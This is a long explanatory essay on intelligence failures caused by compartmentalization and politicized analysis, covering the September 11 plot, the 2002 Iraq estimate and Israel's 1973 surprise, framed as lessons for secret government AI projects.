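# Intelligence failures from compartmentalization and politicized analysis, and their lessons for classified AI projects

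## How intelligence assessments are made and what can distort them

Intelligence services gather information, much of it secret, and use it to write assessments that a government can act on. An assessment is a judgment of what is true or likely, based on inconclusive evidence. Some assessments about war and mass death have been badly wrong, and two explanations recur in the inquiries into these failures and the debates that followed. One is compartmentalization, the practice of dividing secret information so that each person sees only the part judged necessary for their work. The other is politicization, the bending of an assessment to fit a policy preference, whether a leader's or an analyst's own.

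Both problems could arise in a classified AI project, meaning a government-run or government-directed effort to build frontier AI in which the models and test results are secret. Someone in the project has to judge whether a model is safe to use, and the people who build it would hold most of the evidence. They would run the evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave), have a say in who reads the results, and have reasons to hope for good ones. Outside scientists could not repeat the tests. The US government has already ordered some classified testing. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for coordinated action across US agencies on the security of advanced AI and gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models.

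### The path of one report

Suppose an engineer in a foreign ministry tells an American case officer, the CIA employee who handles agents abroad, that a factory has ordered a large number of vacuum pumps. *What is Intelligence?*, a public guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists the steps as direction, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. In this case, direction happened before the engineer spoke, when someone in government asked about the country's weapons rather than its harvest. A leader can therefore influence what the agencies learn by choosing what to ask about, without changing anyone's analysis.

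The case officer writes up what the engineer said, and officials remove details that could identify the engineer before the report circulates widely. A 1995 directive from the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the US intelligence agencies, allowed readers only the details about sources and methods that their official duties required. So the analyst in Washington may learn that the source has good access and a decent record, but not whether last month's report came from the same man.

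Some intelligence reports go only to a short list of named readers, which can make them hard to find even for the people who keep the lists. *CIA HUMINT Compartmentation*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on Iraq (HUMINT is intelligence from human sources), records that officials could not promise the committee's staff a complete set of the restricted reporting on Iraqi weapons because searching for it was so difficult.

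An analyst who does receive the engineer's report compares it with satellite pictures, intercepted calls, trade records and newspapers, then writes an assessment. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which sets the current American rules for this work, requires the writer to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. The engineer's report of an order for pumps is information. The analyst assumes that the factory has no civilian use for such pumps, and so judges that the country is probably enriching uranium. If the assumption is false, the judgment loses its support, even though the engineer told the truth.

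The same rules define the terms analysts use for probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Confidence describes how well supported the judgment is, which depends on the quantity and quality of the sources and on how well the analyst understands the subject. An analyst may judge an event very likely on thin evidence. Because readers confuse the two, the standards forbid stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The agencies adopted the first version of the standards in 2007, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a government page on the rules, so analysts in the three cases below worked without them.

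Supervisors and colleagues then review the draft, and on the gravest questions other agencies join in. The result may be a National Intelligence Estimate, the formal joint assessment of the US intelligence agencies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, a senior executive branch official, a senior military officer or the chair of a congressional committee can request one. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts, can also start one itself. This council first writes terms of reference, which set the questions. One or more analysts then write a draft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), and senior officials from all the agencies negotiate over the text. The heads of the relevant agencies consider it before it goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two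 congressional intelligence committees. An agency that disagrees may record its dissent in the text or in a footnote. A CIA account adds that policymakers take no part in the analysis or the negotiation, to keep the agencies independent.

An estimate carries a good deal of authority because many organizations appear to have reached the same answer, but they may not have reached it independently. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2004 review in which senior intelligence officials found that the drafters were usually the analysts whose earlier papers supplied the material, and that estimates took in little outside opinion. John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, complained that negotiation watered down the judgments. Agreement among agencies shows that their representatives could sign one text, but the text may not show whether the agencies had separate evidence for it.

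Estimates also leave some things out by design, since they deal with foreign developments and do not compare foreign forces with American ones. In late 1990, intelligence analysts concluded, though not in a formal estimate, that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely for that reason, but the ground fighting ended within days. A former committee staff member, disagreeing with those who blamed the analysts, said that nobody had given the committee an assessment of America's own forces or told it that stealth aircraft would take part.

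The finished assessment goes to a leader, who may read it closely, ignore it, or quote only the sentences that support a decision already made. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, calls the last two neglect in an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. He considers politicization worse, and defines it as "the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences". It can be overt, through orders, threats and dismissals, or subtle, through hints about which answers are welcome. Criticism alone doesn't count as politicization. Leaders should be free to call a paper sloppy and demand a better one, and Rovner argues in an interview, SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, that the word stops being useful if it covers every contact between leaders and analysts. He distinguishes politicization by its effect on the product, which is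 that analysts state patchy findings with more confidence than the evidence supports.

### Why the secrecy rules exist

The basic rule for dividing information is need-to-know, so a clearance alone does not give access. Under the White House's December 2009 order on classified information, a person may see a secret only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for authorized government work.

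A clearance is not enough because some people turn after they pass the background check. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information* (2011) points out that very few spies are foreign agents who lied their way through the check. Many more are people who later take a bribe, or who come to resent a supervisor or a policy. Need-to-know limits the damage such insiders can do, according to a U.S. Marine Corps training text. The text says that readers should ask only for what they need, and that holders should make sure whoever asks has a real need. But nobody can ask for a document they have never heard of, and the holder often cannot tell what a stranger in another agency is missing. The 2009 order also encourages sharing, telling agencies to make secrets as accessible as possible to everyone who meets the conditions.

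For the most sensitive material, agencies add compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. ODNI's *Controlled Access Programs*, the directive that governs them in the US intelligence agencies, describes control systems, compartments and sub-compartments. The existence of some programs is itself secret. Only the Director of National Intelligence or the principal deputy may create a controlled access program. Unless a statute requires the program, the director must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary clearance rules would not protect it, and must consider whether other means could protect it at an acceptable risk. The directive also calls for considering whether the restriction would harm planning or operations.

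Sources need protection because exposure can get an agent killed, and because an enemy who learns that someone is reading his messages will change his codes. Weapon designs need protection because the information itself is dangerous, wherever it comes from. Under the 2009 order, historically valuable records normally open after 25 years, but an agency head may withhold those that would reveal a human source or help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

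Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can check the work. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the US classification system, has a right of access to special access programs, which have stricter safeguards than normal. For the most sensitive of these programs, an agency head can restrict that access to the office's director alone.

### Three failures

In the autumn of 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. On October 6, Yom Kippur, both countries attacked. Israel recovered and pushed them back, but lost more than 2,500 soldiers. Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, led the commission of inquiry.

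During the summer of 2001, US agencies expected an attack by al-Qaeda, the Islamist group led by Osama bin Laden, and many officials thought it would happen abroad. On September 11, nineteen hijackers seized four airliners in the United States and killed nearly 3,000 people. A joint inquiry by the two congressional intelligence committees and the later, independent 9/11 Commission both concluded, according to the Congressional Research Service, that a central obstacle had been the failure to combine clues held in different agencies' files.

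The third case erred in the opposite direction. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, written in about four weeks at the request of the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders, stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. After an investigation, the Senate committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's major key judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting", as quoted in *National Intelligence Estimates*. A presidential commission reported separately in 2005.

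### Signals, noise and hindsight

Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian, warned that clues can look obvious in hindsight even when they were hard to pick out at the time. She made this point in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of Japan's surprise attack on the US fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. She borrowed the terms "signal" and "noise" from communications engineering. A signal is evidence that points to what an adversary is really going to do, and noise is everything else that comes in with it, including good evidence for things that never happen. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and some of the messages contained requests for information about ships in Pearl Harbor, but there were also requests about ships in other ports. Much of the evidence pointed to an attack in Southeast Asia, and Japan did attack there as well.

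Suppose that one week in 500 ends in an attack, and that a certain sign, such as cancelled army leave, appears before 90 percent of attacks but also in 10 percent of quiet weeks. An analyst who sees the sign should put the chance of attack at just under 2 percent, because quiet weeks are so much more common. A second sign, equally strong and independent of the first, raises the chance to 14 percent, and a third raises it to 59 percent. If three offices each see one sign and cannot compare them, each will correctly report a chance of under 2 percent, even though the combined evidence puts it at 59 percent.

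Combining signs can also overstate a threat. If all three signs come from one source, they are worth little more than one, and an analyst who multiplies them as if they were independent makes a shared-source error. A service can't avoid both missed attacks and false alarms by lowering its threshold for warning, because a lower threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. Israel missed a real attack in 1973, while the Iraq estimate described weapons that did not exist.

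After an event, the signs that pointed to it seem clearer than they did beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, hindsight bias, in experiments published in 1975. He gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. Some readers were also told which outcome had supposedly occurred. These readers rated that outcome more probable than the others did, and they found the facts that favoured it more relevant. Asking them to answer as if they did not know the outcome did not remove the effect.

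Like Fischhoff's informed readers, an investigator with the complete file on a surprise attack already knows the outcome, and the investigator also has all the reports in one place. That does not excuse every failure, since some warnings were strong when they arrived. But a fair judgment has to consider the similar reports from the same weeks that came to nothing, and establish whether anyone at the time could have seen the decisive ones together.

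## How divided information hid the September 11 plot

US intelligence agencies knew of three of the nineteen September 11 hijackers before the attacks, according to the congressional Joint Inquiry Staff. They were Khalid al-Mihdhar, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Hazmi's younger brother Salem. All three were Saudi citizens, and all three boarded the plane that hit the Pentagon. CIA officers knew from January 2000 that Mihdhar had a US visa, and from March 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI agents who might have looked for them did not learn either fact until late August 2001. Investigators later used cables, emails and computer logs to reconstruct much of what happened between those dates.

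### From Kuala Lumpur to Los Angeles

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned that several al-Qaeda men were planning to travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January. It had their first names, Nawaf, Khalid and Salem. The NSA's database held a record that would have supplied Nawaf's surname, but nobody asked for a search. The CIA identified Khalid as Khalid al-Mihdhar, and its headquarters received a photocopy of his passport, which contained a multiple-entry US visa. He had given New York as his destination on the visa application.

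An FBI agent on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit read this on January 5, 2000, and began drafting a message to the FBI with the visa details at about 9:30 that morning. Only a supervisor in the unit could release such a message, and FBI staff on loan also needed approval to share the information by phone or in person. At about 4 p.m., a CIA desk officer added a note asking him to hold the message for now, on the deputy chief's instruction. The agent emailed about a week later to ask whether it was a "no go", but investigators found no reply.

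The same desk officer wrote in an internal cable that evening that the FBI had Mihdhar's travel documents, so anyone who read it would have thought the documents had been shared. She could not later say who had told her this, and a search of the FBI's files found no trace of them. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), the agent's message was apparently not sent because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. The inspector general's team could not determine whether the documents reached the FBI by another route, but found no sign that anyone in the unit had checked.

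Another CIA officer, posted to FBI headquarters, did tell two supervisors there about the Malaysia meeting. He then wrote down exactly what he had told them, in case the FBI later complained that it had not been informed. He had read the cables about the visa, but he did not mention the visa in his record.

On January 8 Mihdhar, Hazmi and a third man flew to Bangkok, where the CIA lost track of them. In early March, CIA officers in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown on to Los Angeles on January 15. Another office replied that it had read the report "with interest". Nobody told the FBI, and nobody asked the State Department to put either man on its watchlist, which embassies and border posts used to spot suspected terrorists.

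The CIA Office of Inspector General counted 50 to 60 people who read at least one of six cables about the men's travel between January and March 2000, including officers on loan from the FBI and the NSA. Despite the secrecy, then, the facts reached some people who could have used them. Between July 1999 and the attacks, the bin Laden unit also sent out more than 1,000 messages of the kind the agent had drafted, most of them to the FBI, but nobody had the job of making sure the agent's message was sent. The desk officer who had followed the Malaysia meeting had moved to other work when the CIA lost track of the men, and was no longer responsible when the March cable arrived. The CIA had reminded its field offices in December 1999 of their duty to report names for the watchlist, but the inspector general found no functioning program for doing so, and blamed overwork, unclear responsibilities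 and bad management.

Mihdhar and Hazmi lived in San Diego under their own names, and Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory. For a time they rented a room from an FBI informant, but the bureau did not know they were there. Mihdhar left the country in June 2000.

### The photographs

In October 2000 al-Qaeda suicide bombers attacked the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen and killed 17 sailors. FBI agents in New York took on the criminal investigation and soon learned that a man called Khallad had helped direct the bombing. In early January 2001 an informant shared by the FBI and the CIA said he was 90 percent certain that one of the men in a surveillance photograph from Kuala Lumpur was Khallad. Mihdhar had therefore been meeting a suspected organizer of the attack.

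The FBI agent who worked with this informant did not speak his language, and the agent's CIA colleague usually had no time to translate. The identification went into the CIA's internal operational reports, which the FBI agent could not access. CIA leaders later testified that the FBI had known of it from the beginning. The 9/11 Commission concluded from the documents that the FBI's main *Cole* investigators learned of it only after September 11. The two men were friends, so rivalry between the agencies doesn't explain why the information wasn't shared.

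On June 11, 2001, people who together knew most of the story met in New York. An FBI analyst from headquarters, whom the commission calls "Jane", brought three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to show the *Cole* agents. She knew Mihdhar's name, but nobody had told her about his visa or about Khallad. She had also found NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission, so she did not mention them. The New York agents knew of the facility from investigating the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in Africa, and would have recognized it at once.

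"Dave", a CIA analyst at the same meeting, knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad. The agents asked why someone had taken the photographs and where the rest were. Dave volunteered nothing, and later explained that a CIA analyst had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he had known the answers. Two days later Mihdhar received a new American visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

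Investigators finally connected the facts because a CIA official on loan to the FBI had a hunch and asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, to reread the Kuala Lumpur cables in her free time. She found the cable about Mihdhar's visa on her first day, July 24, and the one about Hazmi's flight on August 21. The next day immigration officials told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Both men were already in the United States when they were added to the watchlist on August 24.

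On August 28, Jane sent the FBI's New York office a request to find Mihdhar. She wanted a quick start, yet she labelled the request "routine", which gave the office 30 days. The request went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. When an experienced *Cole* investigator asked to join the search, Jane told him that he could not take part because he worked on criminal cases, and that he should destroy his copy of her request. He wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die".

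### What the wall required and what officials believed

The FBI called the rule Jane had in mind the wall, a separation between investigators who gathered intelligence and those who built criminal cases. It grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which lets a special court approve wiretaps and searches against agents of a foreign power. The government had to certify that it wanted foreign intelligence, so that prosecutors could not use FISA to get around the stricter rules for criminal warrants. Courts accepted FISA evidence at criminal trials if intelligence had been the "primary purpose" of the surveillance. The statute did not forbid sharing information with criminal investigators, and Congress had expected evidence of crimes to reach them.

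In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for contacts between the FBI's intelligence investigators and the Justice Department's prosecutors. Prosecutors could not direct the surveillance, but they could give advice, and the FBI had to notify them when it found signs of a serious federal crime. In practice the FBI consulted prosecutors far less than before. The Justice Department office that took applications to the court had led agents to believe that any contact with prosecutors might lose them a warrant, and an FBI deputy director let agents know that going to prosecutors without that office's permission was a "career stopper". Within about two years the FBI had added a separation between its own criminal and intelligence agents.

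The caution grew after the government told the court in 2000 about errors in roughly 100 FISA applications, many of which concerned how well the FBI was keeping the two kinds of investigation apart. From October 2000, the court made people who read FISA material sign a statement that only the court could approve passing it to criminal investigators. The NSA put a warning on all the counterterrorism reports it sent to the FBI because that was quicker than checking where each one came from. It had earlier put a similar blanket label on its bin Laden reporting, and Jane stayed silent in New York because of a label like this.

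By August 2001, according to the 9/11 Commission, everyone involved was confused about the rules. Agents could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing criminal case because of his suspected link to the *Cole* bombing, and the NSA had already cleared its information for the criminal agent. The experienced investigators could therefore have lawfully joined the search. In November 2002 a special appeals court held that the 1978 statute had never limited the use of foreign intelligence in prosecutions in the way the Justice Department had assumed.

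So the rule that stopped the transfer was broader than anything Congress or Reno had written. Agents had good reason to read the written rules broadly, because sharing too much could end a career, while nobody would notice a fact they hadn't shared. But the wall explains only part of the failure, since nothing in it prevented the CIA from telling the FBI's intelligence agents about Mihdhar's visa in January 2000.

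### Phoenix and Minneapolis

In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to headquarters and to two agents in New York that bin Laden might be sending students to American civil aviation schools. He had noticed how many people of interest to investigators were attending such schools in Arizona. He asked headquarters to list the schools and contact them, discuss his theory with the intelligence agencies, and seek visa information on applicants. Headquarters did none of this, and the New York office took no action. He had addressed the memo to the managers of two headquarters units, but neither saw it before September 11.

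The 9/11 Commission doubted that a prompt response would have uncovered the plot, since the agent was thinking mainly of bombs on aircraft. But a prompt response might have made the FBI take the next case more seriously. That case began on August 15, when the Minneapolis office opened an intelligence investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who could barely fly but was taking lessons on a Boeing 747 simulator. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa, and the FBI agents wanted to search his laptop.

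The FBI agents investigating Moussaoui could not get a criminal warrant or a FISA warrant. Headquarters doubted there was enough evidence of a crime for a criminal warrant, and believed that approaching the local prosecutor would damage any later FISA application. A FISA warrant required evidence that Moussaoui was an agent of a foreign power. French officials connected him with a rebel leader in Chechnya, but the FBI's lawyers did not think that was enough.

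Better evidence about Moussaoui existed elsewhere. Ahmed Ressam, an al-Qaeda trainee caught at the Canadian border in December 1999 with explosives meant for Los Angeles airport, was cooperating with investigators by 2001. After the attacks, he recognized Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps. The British government had treated the FBI's inquiries as one request among many. On September 13, it learned that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda camp and passed this on the same day. The commission judged that either piece of information would have settled the argument over the warrant.

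On August 23 CIA staff briefed their director, George Tenet, on the case under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Tenet regarded it as an FBI matter and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. The commission found no evidence that anyone had told the FBI's acting director, Thomas Pickard, about the case.

The CIA also failed to connect reports within its own organization. In the spring its analysts had studied reports about an al-Qaeda associate known as Mukhtar, who seemed to be planning attacks. In June a source reported that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who turned out to have organized the September 11 plot, was sending people to the United States. On August 28 the bin Laden unit received a cable giving Mohammed's nickname as Mukhtar, but nobody connected it with the spring reports. The branch responsible for Mohammed tracked fugitives and did no analysis.

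*A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that the FBI had no effective analytical program before the attacks and was poorly organized for passing information to other agencies in time. It found no intentional misconduct in the Moussaoui case and considered it unclear whether the agents had probable cause. *Foresight — and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, traces part of the trouble to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which never listed the telltale signs of an attack with hijacked aircraft, such as suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets. Without such a list, nobody was assigned to watch for the Phoenix memo or Moussaoui's arrest, and both had to compete for attention with some 70 other FBI investigations related to bin Laden.

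### Why clues fail to meet

Suppose a plot becomes visible only when three clues reach the same office, and each clue arrives independently. If each has a 50 percent chance of arriving, the chance that all three arrive is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. Raising one clue's chance to 80 percent increases the combined chance to only 20 percent. Even if every clue has an 80 percent chance of arriving, which most people in the system would probably consider a good record, the combined chance is only 51 percent.

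The multiplication applies only if the clues are passed on separately. When one person can open every file, the outcome depends mostly on whether that person looks and what they notice. Mary had access to the CIA's cables and could contact the immigration service directly. Working in her spare time, she took four weeks to connect information that two agencies had failed to combine in more than a year and a half.

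The June meeting in New York showed that getting the information into the same room isn't enough, and a long line of experiments suggests that the problem would remain even without secrecy rules. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president, one of whom was the best on the full set of facts. When every member had read everything, 83 percent of the groups chose him. In other groups, everyone saw his faults, but each member saw only a few of his good points, and different ones. Those groups still had all the facts between them and were free to talk, but only about 18 percent chose him. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

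Chance is part of the explanation. If each of the four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know will come up 76 percent of the time (1 minus 0.7 to the fourth power), compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one knows. Members also arrive with a preference based on what they have read, and they tend to talk about the facts that support it.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared facts, by about two standard deviations, a very large effect in psychology. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch, 2009)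 pooled 72 studies and found a correlation of about 0.42 between sharing information and performing well. The correlation was stronger when researchers measured how much uniquely held information members shared than when they measured how openly members talked.

These results should be read with care, because experimenters construct hidden profiles so that the shared facts favor the wrong answer, and most of the subjects are students with nothing at stake. Real analysts can also go back to the files and ask for more information. But Dave believed a rule barred him from speaking, and the students had no such rule.

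### Organizations that did not adapt

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, thinks the agencies failed because of how they were organized. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she counts 23 times the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot, and argues that the people involved mostly did what their organizations had trained and rewarded them to do. The CIA had developed to watch foreign states, and its officers had never routinely put terrorists on watchlists. The FBI's 56 field offices ran their own cases and valued agents who won convictions more than analysts who looked for patterns. The bureau's head of counterterrorism told the commission he wished he had had 500 analysts working on bin Laden threat information instead of two.

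Outsiders had noticed such problems well before 2001. Zegart collected 340 recommendations for the intelligence agencies from a dozen reports published between 1991 and 2001. The government fully carried out 35 of them and did nothing about 268. She argues that reform failed because large organizations resist change, presidents and legislators have little to gain from a long fight over it, and the system of government lets many committees and departments block it.

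Zegart's account fits the 50 to 60 readers better than an explanation based on restricted access, because it explains why people who had the information did nothing with it. It also explains the division of labor that the 9/11 Commission describes, in which the CIA watched for threats to American interests abroad, domestic agencies waited for evidence of cells at home, and nobody looked for foreigners entering the country to attack. It is less convincing as a measure of how close anyone came to stopping the plot, because Zegart chose her 23 occasions in hindsight and the CIA Office of Inspector General found no "silver bullet" that would have enabled the agencies to prevent the attacks. *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023) includes a different view from Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst, who argues that the problem was more with policy, or with its connection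 to intelligence, than with intelligence alone.

### What wider sharing costs

In February 2001, the FBI was reminded why it needed compartments when it arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen. He had sold secrets to Moscow on and off since 1979, and had searched the bureau's case database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. Opening up systems so that Mary could find the cable about Hazmi would also help a spy like Hanssen find out who was informing on him.

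After the attacks the government opened many files to more readers, and some large leaks followed. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables and several hundred thousand military reports. Manning could read cables from embassies around the world because the State Department had made them available on a military network, partly to improve sharing. The department cut the connection after the leak. People still argue about how much harm the leak did. The general who had led the Pentagon's review testified at Manning's sentencing that he knew of no specific case of anyone killed because of the release, though embassies reported that contacts had become less willing to talk.

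Edward Snowden's leak of NSA documents in 2013 is weaker evidence against sharing between agencies. Much of his access came from his job as a contractor administering computer systems. Even a tightly compartmented agency needs administrators, and its compartments may do little to stop them from leaking.

Immerman and colleagues note that Richard Betts counts the balance between sharing information and protecting sources among the lasting problems of intelligence. These aims may conflict less than they seem to. If each reader of a secret has a one in 10,000 chance of betraying it in a given year, 50 readers create a yearly risk of about 0.5 percent, and 1,000 readers create a risk of nearly 10 percent. The risk grows with the number of readers, but sharing helps only if the few people who need the information are among them. The CIA had already shown its cables on Mihdhar and Hazmi to more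 than 50 people, so telling one squad in New York and the officials who kept the watchlist would have added very little risk.

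## How control of one secret source misled Israel in 1973

In October 1973, Israel depended too much on Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, for warning of an attack. He told the government how likely Egypt and Syria were to attack, and he alone could switch on a set of secret listening devices in Egypt that were supposed to give warning if he was wrong. He refused to switch them on for most of the last week before the war. The army's chief of staff and the defense minister later testified that they had believed the devices were working.

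### The Concept

Zeira based his forecast on what Israelis call the Concept, the belief that Egypt would not attack without certain weapons and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014), the weapons were long-range aircraft able to destroy the Israeli Air Force, and Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep into Egypt.

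The Concept came from good sources and matched Egypt's behavior for several years. But during 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, dropped the plan it described. He decided to seize a limited part of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, under the cover of his existing air defenses, and then bargain for the rest. Military Intelligence missed the change and kept watching for weapons that Sadat had decided not to wait for.

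Zeira's correct forecast in the spring of 1973 made matters worse. Egypt had massed troops along the Suez Canal, and he was the only member of the General Staff who said there would be no war. Sadat held back because Syria was still waiting for Soviet weapons, the journalist Abraham Rabinovich writes in The Jerusalem Post's *Yom Kippur War*. Hanan Shai's *Golda Meir* credits Soviet pressure instead. On either account, Zeira was right for the wrong reason, but Rabinovich thinks the episode discouraged Zeira's superiors from challenging him again. It also made the analysts more confident, as the head of the Egypt desk testified in papers described in Yonah Jeremy Bob's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*.

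Zeira later defended himself by pointing to Egypt's large drills in 1971, 1972 and May 1973. He said an officer who sees the same thing for the fourth time takes it for a drill. But three correct forecasts of no war are weak evidence of skill when war is rare. If each buildup had a 10 percent chance of ending in war, a forecaster who always answered "no war," whatever the evidence, would have a 73 percent chance of being right three times in a row.

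Few people were in a position to argue with Zeira, because Military Intelligence had a near-monopoly on national assessments. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, ran spies, but its head, Zvi Zamir, told the inquiry that it "was not a forum for assessments" (Mitch Ginsburg, *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*). Some lower-ranking officers dissented. The head of naval intelligence warned the navy's commander on September 30. Zeira's nephew, also an intelligence officer, testified that he had lost his place in a meeting because he would not retract an opposing view. When Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded the signals intelligence unit, asked for 100 to 150 reservists, Zeira refused and said that intelligence was supposed to calm the country's nerves.

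Compartmentalization kept facts from some of the dissenters. On September 25 King Hussein of Jordan secretly warned Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syria's army was in position to attack. He had met Sadat and Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, in Cairo two weeks earlier, according to Brookings' *Enigma*. The intelligence officer of Israel's Northern Command, whose staff thought Syria was preparing for war, did not know about the king's visit.

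The dissenters were a minority, though. The head of the Egypt desk said that on October 5 most analysts still expected no war. Ephraim Lapid, then deputy head of the collection department, recalls meetings at which Zeira's deputy Aryeh Shalev asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody raised a hand.

### The special means

Israel's defense depended on early warning because most of its soldiers were reservists, who had civilian jobs and needed time to reach the front. Calling them up for every alarm would have wrecked the economy. Leaders therefore wanted a reliable way to distinguish an exercise from an attack, and they thought they had one in what officials called the "special means of collection."

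Much about these devices is still secret. The fullest public account, Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, draws on the American author Howard Blum, who describes battery-powered taps on buried telephone and cable lines outside Cairo. When Israel sent a signal, the taps switched on, and operators could hear both the calls and conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. The devices helped show that the Egyptian buildup of May 1973 was a drill. After that, senior officials counted on at least 48 hours' notice of a real attack, and the few who knew of the devices called them the country's insurance policy.

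Zeira had good reason to use the special means sparingly. Their batteries ran down, and replacing them meant sending commandos into Egypt. The Egyptians might also find the taps and either remove them or use them to feed Israel false information. Egypt did find some Israeli equipment in the summer of 1973, though accounts differ on whether it was one of the special means or only loosely connected with them. From June the operators ran only a short maintenance test every few weeks, and any wider use required Zeira's approval.

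This arrangement protected the devices, but it also gave Zeira control over the sources meant to check his own assessment. He told the inquiry that these sources would reveal if his analysts were wrong. Yet he also said, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*, "My criterion for turning them on was a situation of uncertainty." Under that criterion, an official who was confident but mistaken would leave the devices off until something else shook his confidence, when he would need them least.

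### The last week

Egypt began another large exercise on Monday, October 1, this time as cover for a real attack. Colonel Menachem Digli, who headed the collection department, had started asking for the devices the day before, and testified that he asked two or three times a day through Thursday. He did not think war was coming, but he told the inquiry that a massive Egyptian exercise during Syria's largest deployment since the 1967 war was unusual enough to justify listening. On Tuesday he saw signs that camouflage nets were coming off and called Zeira's office on the intercom, but the answer was still no.

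Zeira's stated criterion does not explain all of these refusals. He told the inquiry that he had felt uncertain twice, between September 30 and October 1 and between October 4 and 5, but according to Digli he was already refusing during the first period.

On the same Tuesday, Military Intelligence circulated a top-secret review of Syria's plan to capture the Golan Heights. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* quotes its opening, which cited information that a major Syrian attack was expected from the end of September. The review detailed the Syrian preparations, but the analysts interpreted them through the Concept and concluded that Syria was far from believing it could succeed alone.

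During the night of October 4, the Soviet Union, which armed Egypt and Syria, began flying its experts and their families out of both countries. Zeira admitted that he found this the most troubling sign so far, but he still did not expect an attack. At an emergency meeting on Friday morning, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan asked him whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira replied, "Totally quiet."

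According to a report that arrived at 4:45 that afternoon, the Soviets were leaving because the Syrians had told them that Egypt and Syria intended to go to war with Israel. Shalev wrote to the inquiry that Zeira heard the report read out word for word and ordered his staff to hold it back. Zeira said that he did not remember doing so, and that perhaps they had been hoping for something more significant. Meir and the chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, saw the report at 6:35 the next morning, almost 14 hours after it came in.

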